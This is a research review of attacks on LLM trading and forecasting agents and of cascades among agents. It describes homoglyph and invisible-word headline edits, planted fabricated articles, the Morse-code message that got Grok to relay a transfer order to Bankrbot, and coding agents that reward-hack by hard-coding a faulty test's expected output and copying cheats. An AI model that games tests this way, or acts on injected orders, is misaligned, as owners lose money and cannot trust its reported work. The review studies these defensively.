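People often suggest having several agents examine the news before one of them trades. Wang and Saxena compared three such teams with a single agent on eight stocks, running each team 200 times. The single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs.

- **Debate (74%).** Three analysts discussed the news for two rounds, and a trader then read the whole discussion.
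- **Chain (28%).** A news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which reported to the trader.
- **Hierarchical review (9%).** Three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader.

The debaters tended to settle on the false claim, and the trader took their agreement as support. But their agreement did not corroborate the claim, because the analysts had all read the same feed and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the hierarchical team, the false claim still appeared in an intermediate report in every run, but the trader received a hedged summary of it and usually did nothing.

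It is unclear whether the hierarchical team was more discerning or just less responsive to news. It acted on the invented events in 12% of runs, although nothing in its data could have shown that they were false. A true report in the same words would have given the team the same input, and the team would presumably have ignored it just as often. Wang and Saxena report about zero false alarms for the team, but they measured these on feeds with nothing planted, which doesn't test how it handles real breaking news. A team that never acted on news would have scored 0%. To settle the question, researchers would have to mix true reports with false ones and count how often the team acts on each.

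Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, also found that a team's structure can help. They planted relentlessly negative social media posts about Apple and replayed a month of trading from late 2021. In the basic team, one analyst read the posts, two others read company accounts and news, and a coordinator combined their views. The coordinator's forecast shifted about half as far as that of the analyst who read the posts. As the share of planted posts rose from 15% to 75%, the team's return for the month fell by between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points. A single agent lost 5.2 to 6.2 points. The best design, with three coordinators that each compared different sources, lost at most 1.1 points. The designs ranked in much the same order with a second small model, but one stock in one month is weak evidence. Also, when false posts scare an agent away from a stock, the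 agent loses money only if the price rises.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, concluded that no team structure was inherently safe. Voting helped only while enough agents remained unaffected and agreed with each other. A hierarchy can filter what its lower agents pass up, but it has no protection against a fault in the agent at the top. When the researchers tampered with the input of the risk manager, which made the final decision, they got the trade they wanted on more than 95% of the days when the team had planned something else.

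### Hidden text and small edits

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways human readers would not see. They replaced letters in company names with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, or added invisible words. Their simulated trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's score for the tone of the news. When the language model was FinBERT, a small model for financial text, the swapped letters prevented the system from recognising the company in 99% of about 6,000 headlines. The invisible words reversed the tone score for 66%.

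Each trial altered one stock's headlines on one day out of 14 months. The total return over the whole period was 19.2% without any changes, and it fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the letters and 3.2 with the invisible words. The most damaging trial lowered the return by 17.7 points, but a trial that changed another stock's headlines one day later raised it by 4.6. One changed trade alters the money available for every later trade, so these figures depend heavily on the simulated system.

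This weakness is easier to fix than a tendency to believe ordinary false reports, because software can compare what a person would see with what the program reads. A short cleaning program removed the foreign letters every time, although an attacker could try other characters. OpenAI's o3, one of ten models tested, usually recognised the foreign letters without help, and they affected its trades on only 8% of days.

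In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real articles, such as replacing a figure or a cause, and used the agent's reactions to choose later edits. The attacker could also alter the agent's instructions, for instance to make it overconfident. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.7%), even though 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false. When the attacker could not alter the instructions, the attack changed 14 decisions.

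Giving the agent a summary of past prices reduced the number from 16 to 11. The summary also reduced the share of false articles in the news the agent retrieved to 42%, so the agent may have become more sceptical or may just have read fewer of them. Checking news against recent prices could also make an agent slow to believe surprising news that is true.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Planted text | Test data | Measure | Result |
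|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item of false or slanted news | 15 stocks, one day | Any change of decision | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Small edits to real news | Bitcoin, 60 days | Any change of decision | 26.7% |
| Na and colleagues | Fabricated articles, 10% of the news | Five assets, 61 days | Change to the attacker's chosen action | 19–22% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Altered headlines, one stock on one day | Ten stocks, 14 months | Return | Down 3.2–3.7 points on average |
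| Sua and colleagues | Negative posts, 15–75% of posts read | Apple, one month | Forecasts and return | Down 0.6–4.4 points |

The last two results are losses, so they can't be compared with the percentages above them. The percentages also measure different things. Suppose an agent would normally buy on four days out of ten, hold on four and sell on two, and an attacker wants it to sell. False news turns two purchases into holds and one hold into a sale. If any change counts as a success, the success rate is 30%. Na and colleagues would count only the new sale, out of the eight days when the agent wasn't already going to sell, giving a rate of 12.5%.

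However, the way results were counted explains little of the gap between 62% and about 20%. In a further test with 22 kinds of invented event, Wang and Saxena's agent changed its decision in 55% of runs and took exactly the action the attacker wanted in 48%.

How the news reaches the trading agent probably matters more. In the system that Na and colleagues tested, several agents handled the news before a final decision, and Wang and Saxena's closest equivalent, the chain, had a success rate of 28%. The kind of claim also matters. Among the 22 events, the success rate ranged from 87% for a rumour about export controls to 22% for disappointing earnings, so small edits to routine articles would probably have less effect than the most dramatic false stories.

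The studies still disagree on whether false news works better than planted instructions. Wang and Saxena report that it works far better, but Na and colleagues found that instructions hidden in social media posts changed 24–30% of decisions, slightly more than fabricated news did. That slight difference could be chance, but Wang and Saxena's result may still hold only for their agent and their texts.

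A count of all changes may also include those caused by harmless text. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles about a question, up to 32% of the forecasts that could cross the 50% line did so. Wang and Saxena ruled out random changes but did not test neutral news. They note that removing a few words stopped one attack, which suggests that the content mattered at least in that case.

False news can change an agent's decisions without costing it much money. In the Bitcoin test, the agent earned 22.3% with the false news and 23.5% without it, and three competing attack methods raised its return to between 40% and 53%. Wang and Saxena found that a single planted item changed the final value of a $10,000 account by an average of $125 or less. All these tests replay fixed prices, so they leave out any effect of the agents' own orders on the market.

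### What is known about current models

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The evidence from GPT-5 and o3 suggests that better models will notice more contradictions and strange characters, but not that they can tell whether a plain, well-written report is true.

Wang and Saxena's agent had no tools, so it had to decide from the text in front of it. A current agent with web access could look for confirmation, and could have exposed the false Bitcoin post of January 2024 that way. These studies therefore probably overstate the danger to an agent that checks official sources before it trades, although nobody has measured by how much.

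Searching more widely is less reliable. In Lu and Zhang's tests, the programs retrieved 84% of the planted articles and rated them more relevant than the genuine ones (5.8 against 3.4 out of 6). One defence made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. A single planted article then had almost no effect, but five still pushed 52% of the eligible forecasts over the 50% line because they outnumbered the genuine articles.

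An agent's owner can rerun a real trade without a suspect report only if they have a record of everything the agent read and remembered at the time. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

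## Simulated markets filled with language-model agents

In a simulated market, unlike in the tests with replayed prices, one agent's sale can lower the price that the next agent sees. Researchers fix the true value of an imaginary share, fill the market with agents and let their orders set the price. The results depend heavily on which other traders the researchers include.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade a single holding of shares, then let hundreds of simulated agents trade with the same habits.

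### Decisions on a false report and four old hoaxes

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. Each description gave recent prices, with a change of between −6% and +6% in five minutes. The agent held 300 shares, which it had either just bought or was already losing 3% on. Some descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, and the rest included no news.

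The researchers also tried four hoaxes that had moved real markets: the Emulex press release, the AP tweet, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly.

| False text | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation (invented for the test) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
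| AP tweet, without Obama's name | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Sales in response to the SEC report nearly always covered the whole holding.

Luna chose to hold in 318 of its 324 decisions on the AP and Pentagon reports, and in 307 of these replies it noted that the report needed confirmation. Most owners would want that reaction. But Luna usually sold on the SEC report, which had no source, so its caution seems to depend more on the kind of claim than on the evidence for it.

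Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the AP tweet, but in only 28% when they restored the name. Most of its other replies to the restored version mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. The model had evidently learned about the hack in training but did not recognise the tweet without the name. A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look sceptical when it is only recalling the hoax from its training data. Some of Luna's caution may also come from such recall.

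The models also differed when there was no news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its holding was at a loss. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold, depending on whether it was already losing money.

### Why the false report crashes the market

The simulated share is worth $100 throughout and trades for one hour. Each second its price changes by

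ΔP = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

where λ is the price change per share. It starts at $0.0004 and rises up to fivefold when prices become volatile, which imitates the loss of liquidity in May 2010. Value traders know what the share is worth. Together they buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, about as long as one published multi-agent design takes. To save on model calls, the agents follow the measured probabilities.

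The false SEC report arrives after ten minutes and reaches about 14 of every 15 agents. In a market without agents, the price never falls more than 0.1% below $100. This is a weak baseline, because the value traders don't read news and the noise alone would cause a dip of about that size.

Wang and Saxena count a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The report caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the price fell by 9.6% on average.

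The speed of the sales explains most of this. The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as the agents sell:

80 × D = shares sold per second

where D is the number of dollars below $100. About 373 of the 400 agents see the report, and they sell 112,000 shares within one 240-second round, or 467 a second. That gives a D of $5.83. The simulated fall was deeper, probably because the orders arrive unevenly in a market that is losing liquidity. In a separate test, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. The agents do more damage with slightly fewer shares because they sell more than twice as fast.

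The price recovers within minutes as the value traders buy. By then the agents have sold 63% of their owners' shares at prices at least 5% below true value. An attacker who had shorted the stock before planting the report would profit without hacking any agent.

The agents in this market cannot read each other's output, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in response to the report regardless of how the price had moved. The crash therefore happened mainly because agents reacted to the same report.

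### Selling into a fall that began elsewhere

Agents can also deepen a price fall when nobody has planted anything. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The price fell 9.2% in a market without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 23.7% with 800.

Here the agents affect each other through the price. The outside sales leave the agents' holdings at a loss, which makes DeepSeek more likely to sell. The resulting sales lower the price again before other agents decide again. In one run, the agents' sales arrived near the end of the outside selling and pushed the price from about $91 to $82. The price fell further when the agents decided more often, because the value traders had less time to absorb each round of sales. When the agents decided every 60 seconds, it fell 35.9%.

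The 17.3% fall is the result for DeepSeek agents only. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and Luna agents did not deepen the fall because Luna does not sell on price alone. The probabilities are based on only nine answers for each market state. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, the DeepSeek figure stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. Gemini's results were much less stable. With 800 Gemini agents, the slower sale of 120,000 shares caused a flash crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the draw.

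### Corroboration, order freezes and price bands

The table gives the deepest average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under each control.

| Control | False report | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange price bands | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Corroboration works perfectly against the false report because Wang and Saxena assumed that no second source would confirm it. When they let the check fail for half of the 400 agents, as it might if another outlet copied the story, 88% of runs crashed. Corroboration has no effect on the outside crash, in which the agents act on prices.

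**Order freeze.** Software outside the model stops all new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price drops by more than about 16 cents within a minute. That threshold is three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market, given the noise in this simulation. One agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents, so two sales close together are enough to trigger the freeze, and most of the other agents never get to sell.

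The same sensitivity causes false alarms. In an hour without a shock, the freeze stopped DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

The simulation also favors the freeze in one respect, because its value traders never leave the market. On 6 May 2010, many of the firms that paused were buyers, and prices collapsed without them. In the simulation, freezing the DeepSeek agents removes mostly sellers. Freezing agents that normally buy could do harm that can't appear in this simulation.

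American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if it stays at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes. The false report never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, and the four hoaxes never triggered one in 1,500 runs.

The band failed because it moved down with the price. If a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average is then $96.80. The lower edge of the band is 5% below that average, at $91.96, so an 8% fall stays just inside it. The bands did help in the faster outside crash, where they paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

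### Halting an agent or selling its shares

The hard limits in the table cap an agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. They use the broker's prices, so nothing an agent reads can override them. The market still crashed in 6% of runs after the false report, because many agents sold before any of them had reached the loss limit.

A stop-loss can use the same 3% threshold, but it sells the shares instead of halting the agent. When Wang and Saxena tried this, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Adding the order freeze did not protect the market in the outside crash, because stop-loss sales bypassed the freeze.

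The branching ratio helps explain the difference. Suppose the 400 agents have stop-loss prices spread evenly between $95 and $97. A forced sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, enough to reach the stop-loss prices of about 24 other agents. One sale therefore triggers about 24 more, totaling about 7,200 shares, while the value traders buy only 320 shares a second at $96. An agent that halts doesn't sell, so its loss can't push another agent over its limit.

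A stop-loss is often sensible for a single investor because one small sale barely moves the price, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of agents use similar thresholds on the same share. Halting is also risky, because the owner keeps a share that may go on falling. The researchers tested this by cutting the true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulated value traders knew the new value at once. In a market where nobody knows it, the agents' sales might be needed for the price to reach it.

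### Changes that make the crash less likely

Wang and Saxena varied many of their assumptions, and several changes weakened the effect of the false report.

- **Uneven decision times.** Real agents don't share a clock. When each agent's interval between decisions was anywhere from 60 to 600 seconds, only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed. With 600 agents, 97% did.
- **Split orders.** If each agent sold in two equal parts, 200 agents crashed the market in 13–17% of runs instead of 87–93%, and with four parts they never did. With 400 agents, every run still crashed.
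- **Mixed personas.** The researchers told the models to act for five kinds of investor, such as a retiree or a day trader. The buy-and-hold and value investors mostly ignored the report, and the crash rate with 200 DeepSeek agents fell from 92% to 4%. With 400 agents it was again 100%.
- **Deeper markets.** In a market five times as deep, a crash in every run took 1,500 agents instead of 300.

These changes mostly raise the number of agents needed for a crash, as the formula for D would suggest. However, Luna agents, which did not normally sell when prices fell, did so when given a momentum-trader persona. With mixed personas, 400 agents turned the slow outside sale into a flash crash every time.

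Using stored probabilities instead of live model calls made little difference. In a check with 10,003 live calls, Luna made each decision in the ten minutes after the report, at prices its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the stored probabilities.

Whether enough agents exist to cause such a crash depends on how much money they hold. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents would be about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single thinly traded share, while Robinhood's agent accounts contained about $1,700 each on average. Together, the 1,500 agents hold $45 million, equal to about 18% of the total in Robinhood's agent accounts. Even the 400 agents in the basic market hold $12 million, or about 5%. A crash of this kind is therefore hard to imagine today except in very small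 companies, unless professional firms run similar agents with much more money.

### When the agents are supposed to correct the price

The value traders in that market can't be fooled. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market without them. Language models traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random, and a market maker quoted prices. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the models received a noisy estimate of it.

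When the models had accurate information, they acted as value traders, and the price stayed closer to the true value as their number increased. In a market without noise traders, the average error was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling agents to use a lower figure. In a market of models alone, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

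Crashes in Wang and Saxena's market reversed within minutes because the value traders kept buying. In this study, the traders who should have corrected the price were themselves misled anew in every round. The test was harsh, since nobody contradicted the comments and part of their effect may have come from the instruction rather than the false claim. It also used only three runs per setting.

Ross and colleagues also asked whether better models act more alike. They gave seven models 64 market situations and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value. The rest was more similar between pairs of capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. If that's right, buying models from several companies would protect a market less than one might hope. But seven models give only 21 pairs, with each model appearing in six of them. The part of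 the decisions being compared also included reactions to trends and analysts' views, and two good models may react alike because both interpret that information sensibly.

The agents' instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market with a full order book and told the agents to trade as value investors, momentum traders or market makers. They kept to these roles even when they lost money, whereas an ordinary trader usually drops a losing strategy eventually. Depending on the mix of roles, the market produced prices close to true value, bubbles or slow reactions to news. Lopez-Lira warns that agents with similar models could respond alike and amplify instability.

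### A society in which a few agents lie

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a social network, so that agents could post messages as well as trade. In the main scenario, some agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up a share to sell it at a higher price. The society counts as collapsed if, within 30 days, harmful messages spread widely and either the price or liquidity is severely disrupted.

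In a society of 100 agents, about five harmful ones (4.7%) gave an even chance of collapse. In a society of 2,000, it took about 44 (2.2%). A larger society can therefore withstand more harmful agents, but only if they make up a smaller share of the population. An operator who can create accounts cheaply cares about the number of harmful agents, while a platform that bans a constant share of bad accounts should worry about the percentage that remain.

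In the experiments, letting messages reach more agents lowered the number of liars needed to cause a collapse, while making the agents more conformist hardly changed it. This suggests limiting how widely one agent can broadcast, which may be easier than making every reader more independent. The pattern with population size also appeared when simple rules controlled the agents, so it probably has more to do with the network and the market than with language models. The cutoffs for collapse are specific to the simulator, and one of three other kinds of manipulation never reached them.

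### Experiments in which models herd less than people

All of these simulations might suggest that language models are natural herd animals. Several experiments with human comparison groups found the opposite.

Hansen and Lee repeated a trading experiment in which each trader gets a private signal, correct 70% of the time, about whether a share is worth 100 or nothing. Traders act in turn and see earlier trades. In one version, the models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions and the finance professionals in 46%. In another, the price moved much less because the market maker assumed that the share's value had probably not changed. There, the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%.

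This was because most of the models, according to the reasons they gave, valued the share at 70 after good news and 30 after bad news, and ignored what other traders had done. In one session, four sales in a row had helped push the price down to 15.52. An agent with bad news still bought, because 15.52 was less than 30. But the sales were evidence that other traders also had bad news, so the share was probably worth nothing.

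Ignoring the crowd therefore sometimes lowered the models' earnings. Once the researchers told the models when following others would be profitable, the models did so in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units. A firm that trains its agents to make a profit might reintroduce some of the herding.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in an experiment known for producing bubbles among people. A share pays an average of 0.7 per period while cash earns 5% interest, so the share is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14. Traders know that they will receive 14 for it at the end. Even so, the average price across 19 human markets typically differed from 14 by about 21. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was about 0.7. For GPT-3.5, the worst of six models, it was about 5.

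The models with the most stable prices traded the share at almost exactly its textbook price. Their training data may have included this classic experiment, much as Gemini's included the AP hack. Grok-2, however, produced a small bubble and crash. In three markets that mixed all six models, prices stayed near 14 in two and rose in a bubble in the third, though the bubble was smaller than those people tend to produce.

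The problem seems to persist in more recent models. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 of them with the same share value and again found bubbles. Agents expected recent price rises to continue, and during bubbles some of them wrote that they planned to profit from the rise. The agents consistently traded on their own forecasts, which people often fail to do. Instructions that discouraged such habits made the bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made the bubbles larger.

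The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues is the main evidence on the other side. The models followed popularity more than people did and were worse at recovering from an early mistake. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had. The models showed no such improvement on average when popular songs came first in the list. However, the choices of models that reason before they answer differed much less from independent choices than the other models' choices did, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

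### Selling together without following anyone

The herding experiments and the simulated crashes conflict less than they seem to. The traders in Hansen and Lee's experiment received separate signals, so relying on those signals preserved useful differences among them. After a planted headline, all the agents have the same evidence, so an agent that trusts its own evidence and ignores the crowd will still sell along with everyone else who has read the headline. Independence does help when a crash spreads through prices, and Luna agents never deepened such a crash unless their persona included an instruction to follow the trend.

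When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. A market full of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents would have moved the wrong way without herding, because each agent would have made the same mistake on its own. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this mistake.

None of this evidence comes from real trading. Economists can measure herding by checking whether more investors buy the same share than chance would explain, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applied such a measure to live trading by agents. Brokerages have the trading records needed for such a study.

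## Agents that act on what other agents publish

There is little direct evidence on agent chains outside financial markets. It includes two incidents on X in which one bot moved money because of another's post, and experiments in which models read text that other models wrote. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the threats it is concerned with as "not yet widely observed in practice". The public archive of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, could eventually provide more evidence, but only about what agents post there.

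### A chatbot with a wallet

Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, answers users publicly on X. Bankrbot, run by the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in their posts. It automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok got a wallet this way, and according to Bankr, nobody at xAI administered it.

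On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token, a digital coin that anyone can issue, for Bankrbot to create. Grok suggested "DebtReliefBot" (DRB) in a public reply that ForkLog quotes. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that Bankrbot acted on that reply and issued the token. But Peaster's *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025) reports that the user issued it through Bankrbot, and BlockTempo reports that the user told Bankrbot to go ahead after Grok answered.

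If The Block is right, Grok's reply was the trigger. According to the other two versions, Grok only named something a person had ordered. People helped in either case, because Bankrbot at the time required an account to hold five million of Bankr's own tokens, and someone from its community sent them to Grok's wallet.

Users soon got Grok to name 16 more tokens. On 9 March Grok wrote that DRB was the first token it had proposed, and DRB's total value jumped from at most $2.5 million to $16.7 million, then fell by more than 64%, and later passed $30 million. Grok also wrote that it had created the token without human involvement. BlockTempo says this was wrong, but traders, probably mostly people, bid the price up anyway.

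An early warning came on the day of DRB's launch, when Bankr's founder wrote that someone had tricked Grok into sending away fees it had earned from the tokens. By 13 March Bankrbot no longer responded to Grok, which the founder said was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

The public record of this episode contains an error that may itself be a relay error. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), Grok exploited a loophole to create a wallet on the Solana network. The Block reported in more detail that Bankrbot created the wallet automatically on a different network, Base. The software that wrote the summary may have copied the mistake from a news article or made it up. Either way, an agent that looks up past incidents could now read it on the website of an international organisation.

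The second incident came on 4 May 2026. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs it from posts on X. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token that gave it wider powers to transfer money. The attacker had sent this token as a gift, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB, worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The attacker's message has since disappeared, so the account of its contents is second-hand.

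Grok apparently translated the message correctly. Bankrbot made the mistake, because it could not distinguish an order from Grok from someone else's order that Grok was repeating. Checking the source would not have helped, since the reply came from the account that controlled the wallet. Asking for confirmation might not have helped either. Because there was no administrator at xAI, the question would have gone back to Grok, and the attacker could have sent another coded message.

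An earlier version of Bankr's software had prevented this problem by ignoring all replies from Grok, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the program. Knight Capital made a similar mistake with the counter that stopped Power Peg. Testing the old safeguard on the new code would probably have caught the fault in both cases.

Bankr said that about 80% of the money came back, but a group from the token's community said the attacker offered to return it only after they had found out who he was. Nobody could cancel this transfer the way exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 crash.

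### Cheating among coding agents

In both incidents, one system's text affected one other system. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when many agents can read each other's work. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

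Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. Agents in a team could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise.

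Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six commercial models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

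Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but some agents also cheated without an example. Of 68 lone agents that read a single sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and did not read the sentence.

Agents often cited the label "accepted" in their written reasoning as grounds for copying code, but the label only meant that the code had passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account made a similar mistake by relying on a jump in share prices.

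Vaid also tried several ways to discourage copying. The table shows the share of agents that cheated with and without each one.

| Addition | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| An honest agent's note above its own code in the record | 96% | 93% |
| A header stating that the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
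| A note that the test was known to be faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| One warning in the team chat, cheat not labelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat not labelled | 76% | 2.5% |

The warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted the cheat. In an experiment comparing the two cases, 20% of warned agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. Rejecting a cheat also had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then read the record cheated anyway. They could still see code in the record that would pass the faulty test. Deleting the cheat might have worked better than labelling it, but Vaid did not test that.

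Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), even though the new record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The notes seem to have left out most of the bad example, although summaries can also harm a chain by leaving out evidence.

### How much of the spread was copying

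In the largest experiment, each agent in a network of 256 saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. On one programming problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

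Copying can't explain all of this. Eleven per cent of 191 is 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so on average at least 15 agents per network cheated in the first round without having seen anyone do it. Vaid noticed this and ran a separate experiment. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. All the agents also had the same faulty test, so the result is partly a common-input failure.

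On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. The 2% figure probably includes these agents. If so, the gap between 44% and 2% reflects the difference between the two problems as well as the influence of neighbours. The experiments that changed only one line of the record are better evidence that agents copy. It is also hard to state a single branching ratio, because the same cheat spread widely on one problem and not at all on the other.

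### Machine-written news in a forecaster's archive

In Lu and Zhang's forecasting tests, one language model wrote the planted articles and another acted on them. Five articles per question worked well, but even a single article pushed 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Ten articles pushed 89% across. The articles also misled a forecaster from a different model family, so the writer and the reader did not have to share a model.

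One of the forecasters had instructions to distrust single-source reports, and it kept only the most relevant articles. This made it more accurate on ordinary news and slightly easier to fool. The stricter filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the planted ones. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were planted, compared with 4.1 of the 10 kept by the less strict version.

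Lu and Zhang used small models and added the articles to their own copy of a news archive, without publishing anything. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, repeated the attack on five frontier models, again with a private archive. Placing a fabricated article at the top of what the model read reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted it. Rerunning the forecasts with nothing added reversed 17%. A genuine article in the same position changed about a third as many decisions as a fabricated one, so most of the effect came from what the article claimed.

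They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from public descriptions. In one, the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search the news separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. At least one of the ten found the planted article in 88% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. But each agent read about 22 passages, which diluted the article's effect, so both systems changed 33% of the opposing stock forecasts. Most of the changes in the single-search system were ordinary random variation.

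The owner of such a system might not notice the attack. The forecasts now followed the attacker's guesses about which way a share price would move, but their average accuracy barely changed because those guesses were right some of the time.

### Why researchers turn to markets

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists spreading errors, correlated failures and feedback loops among the risks of systems with many agents. It recommends learning from the regulation of financial markets. It cites Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the 2010 crash, among other work, to support the claim that errors may be acceptable in isolation but compound in a network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the related argument that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

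The experiments and incidents support much of the comparison. The AIA Forecaster's ten agents shared a common input, and the coding agents' output became their teammates' input. Speed is a weaker similarity, since language-model agents are slower than trading programs. But a chain of agents only has to act before anyone can intervene, and in May 2026 the attacker's profile on X disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

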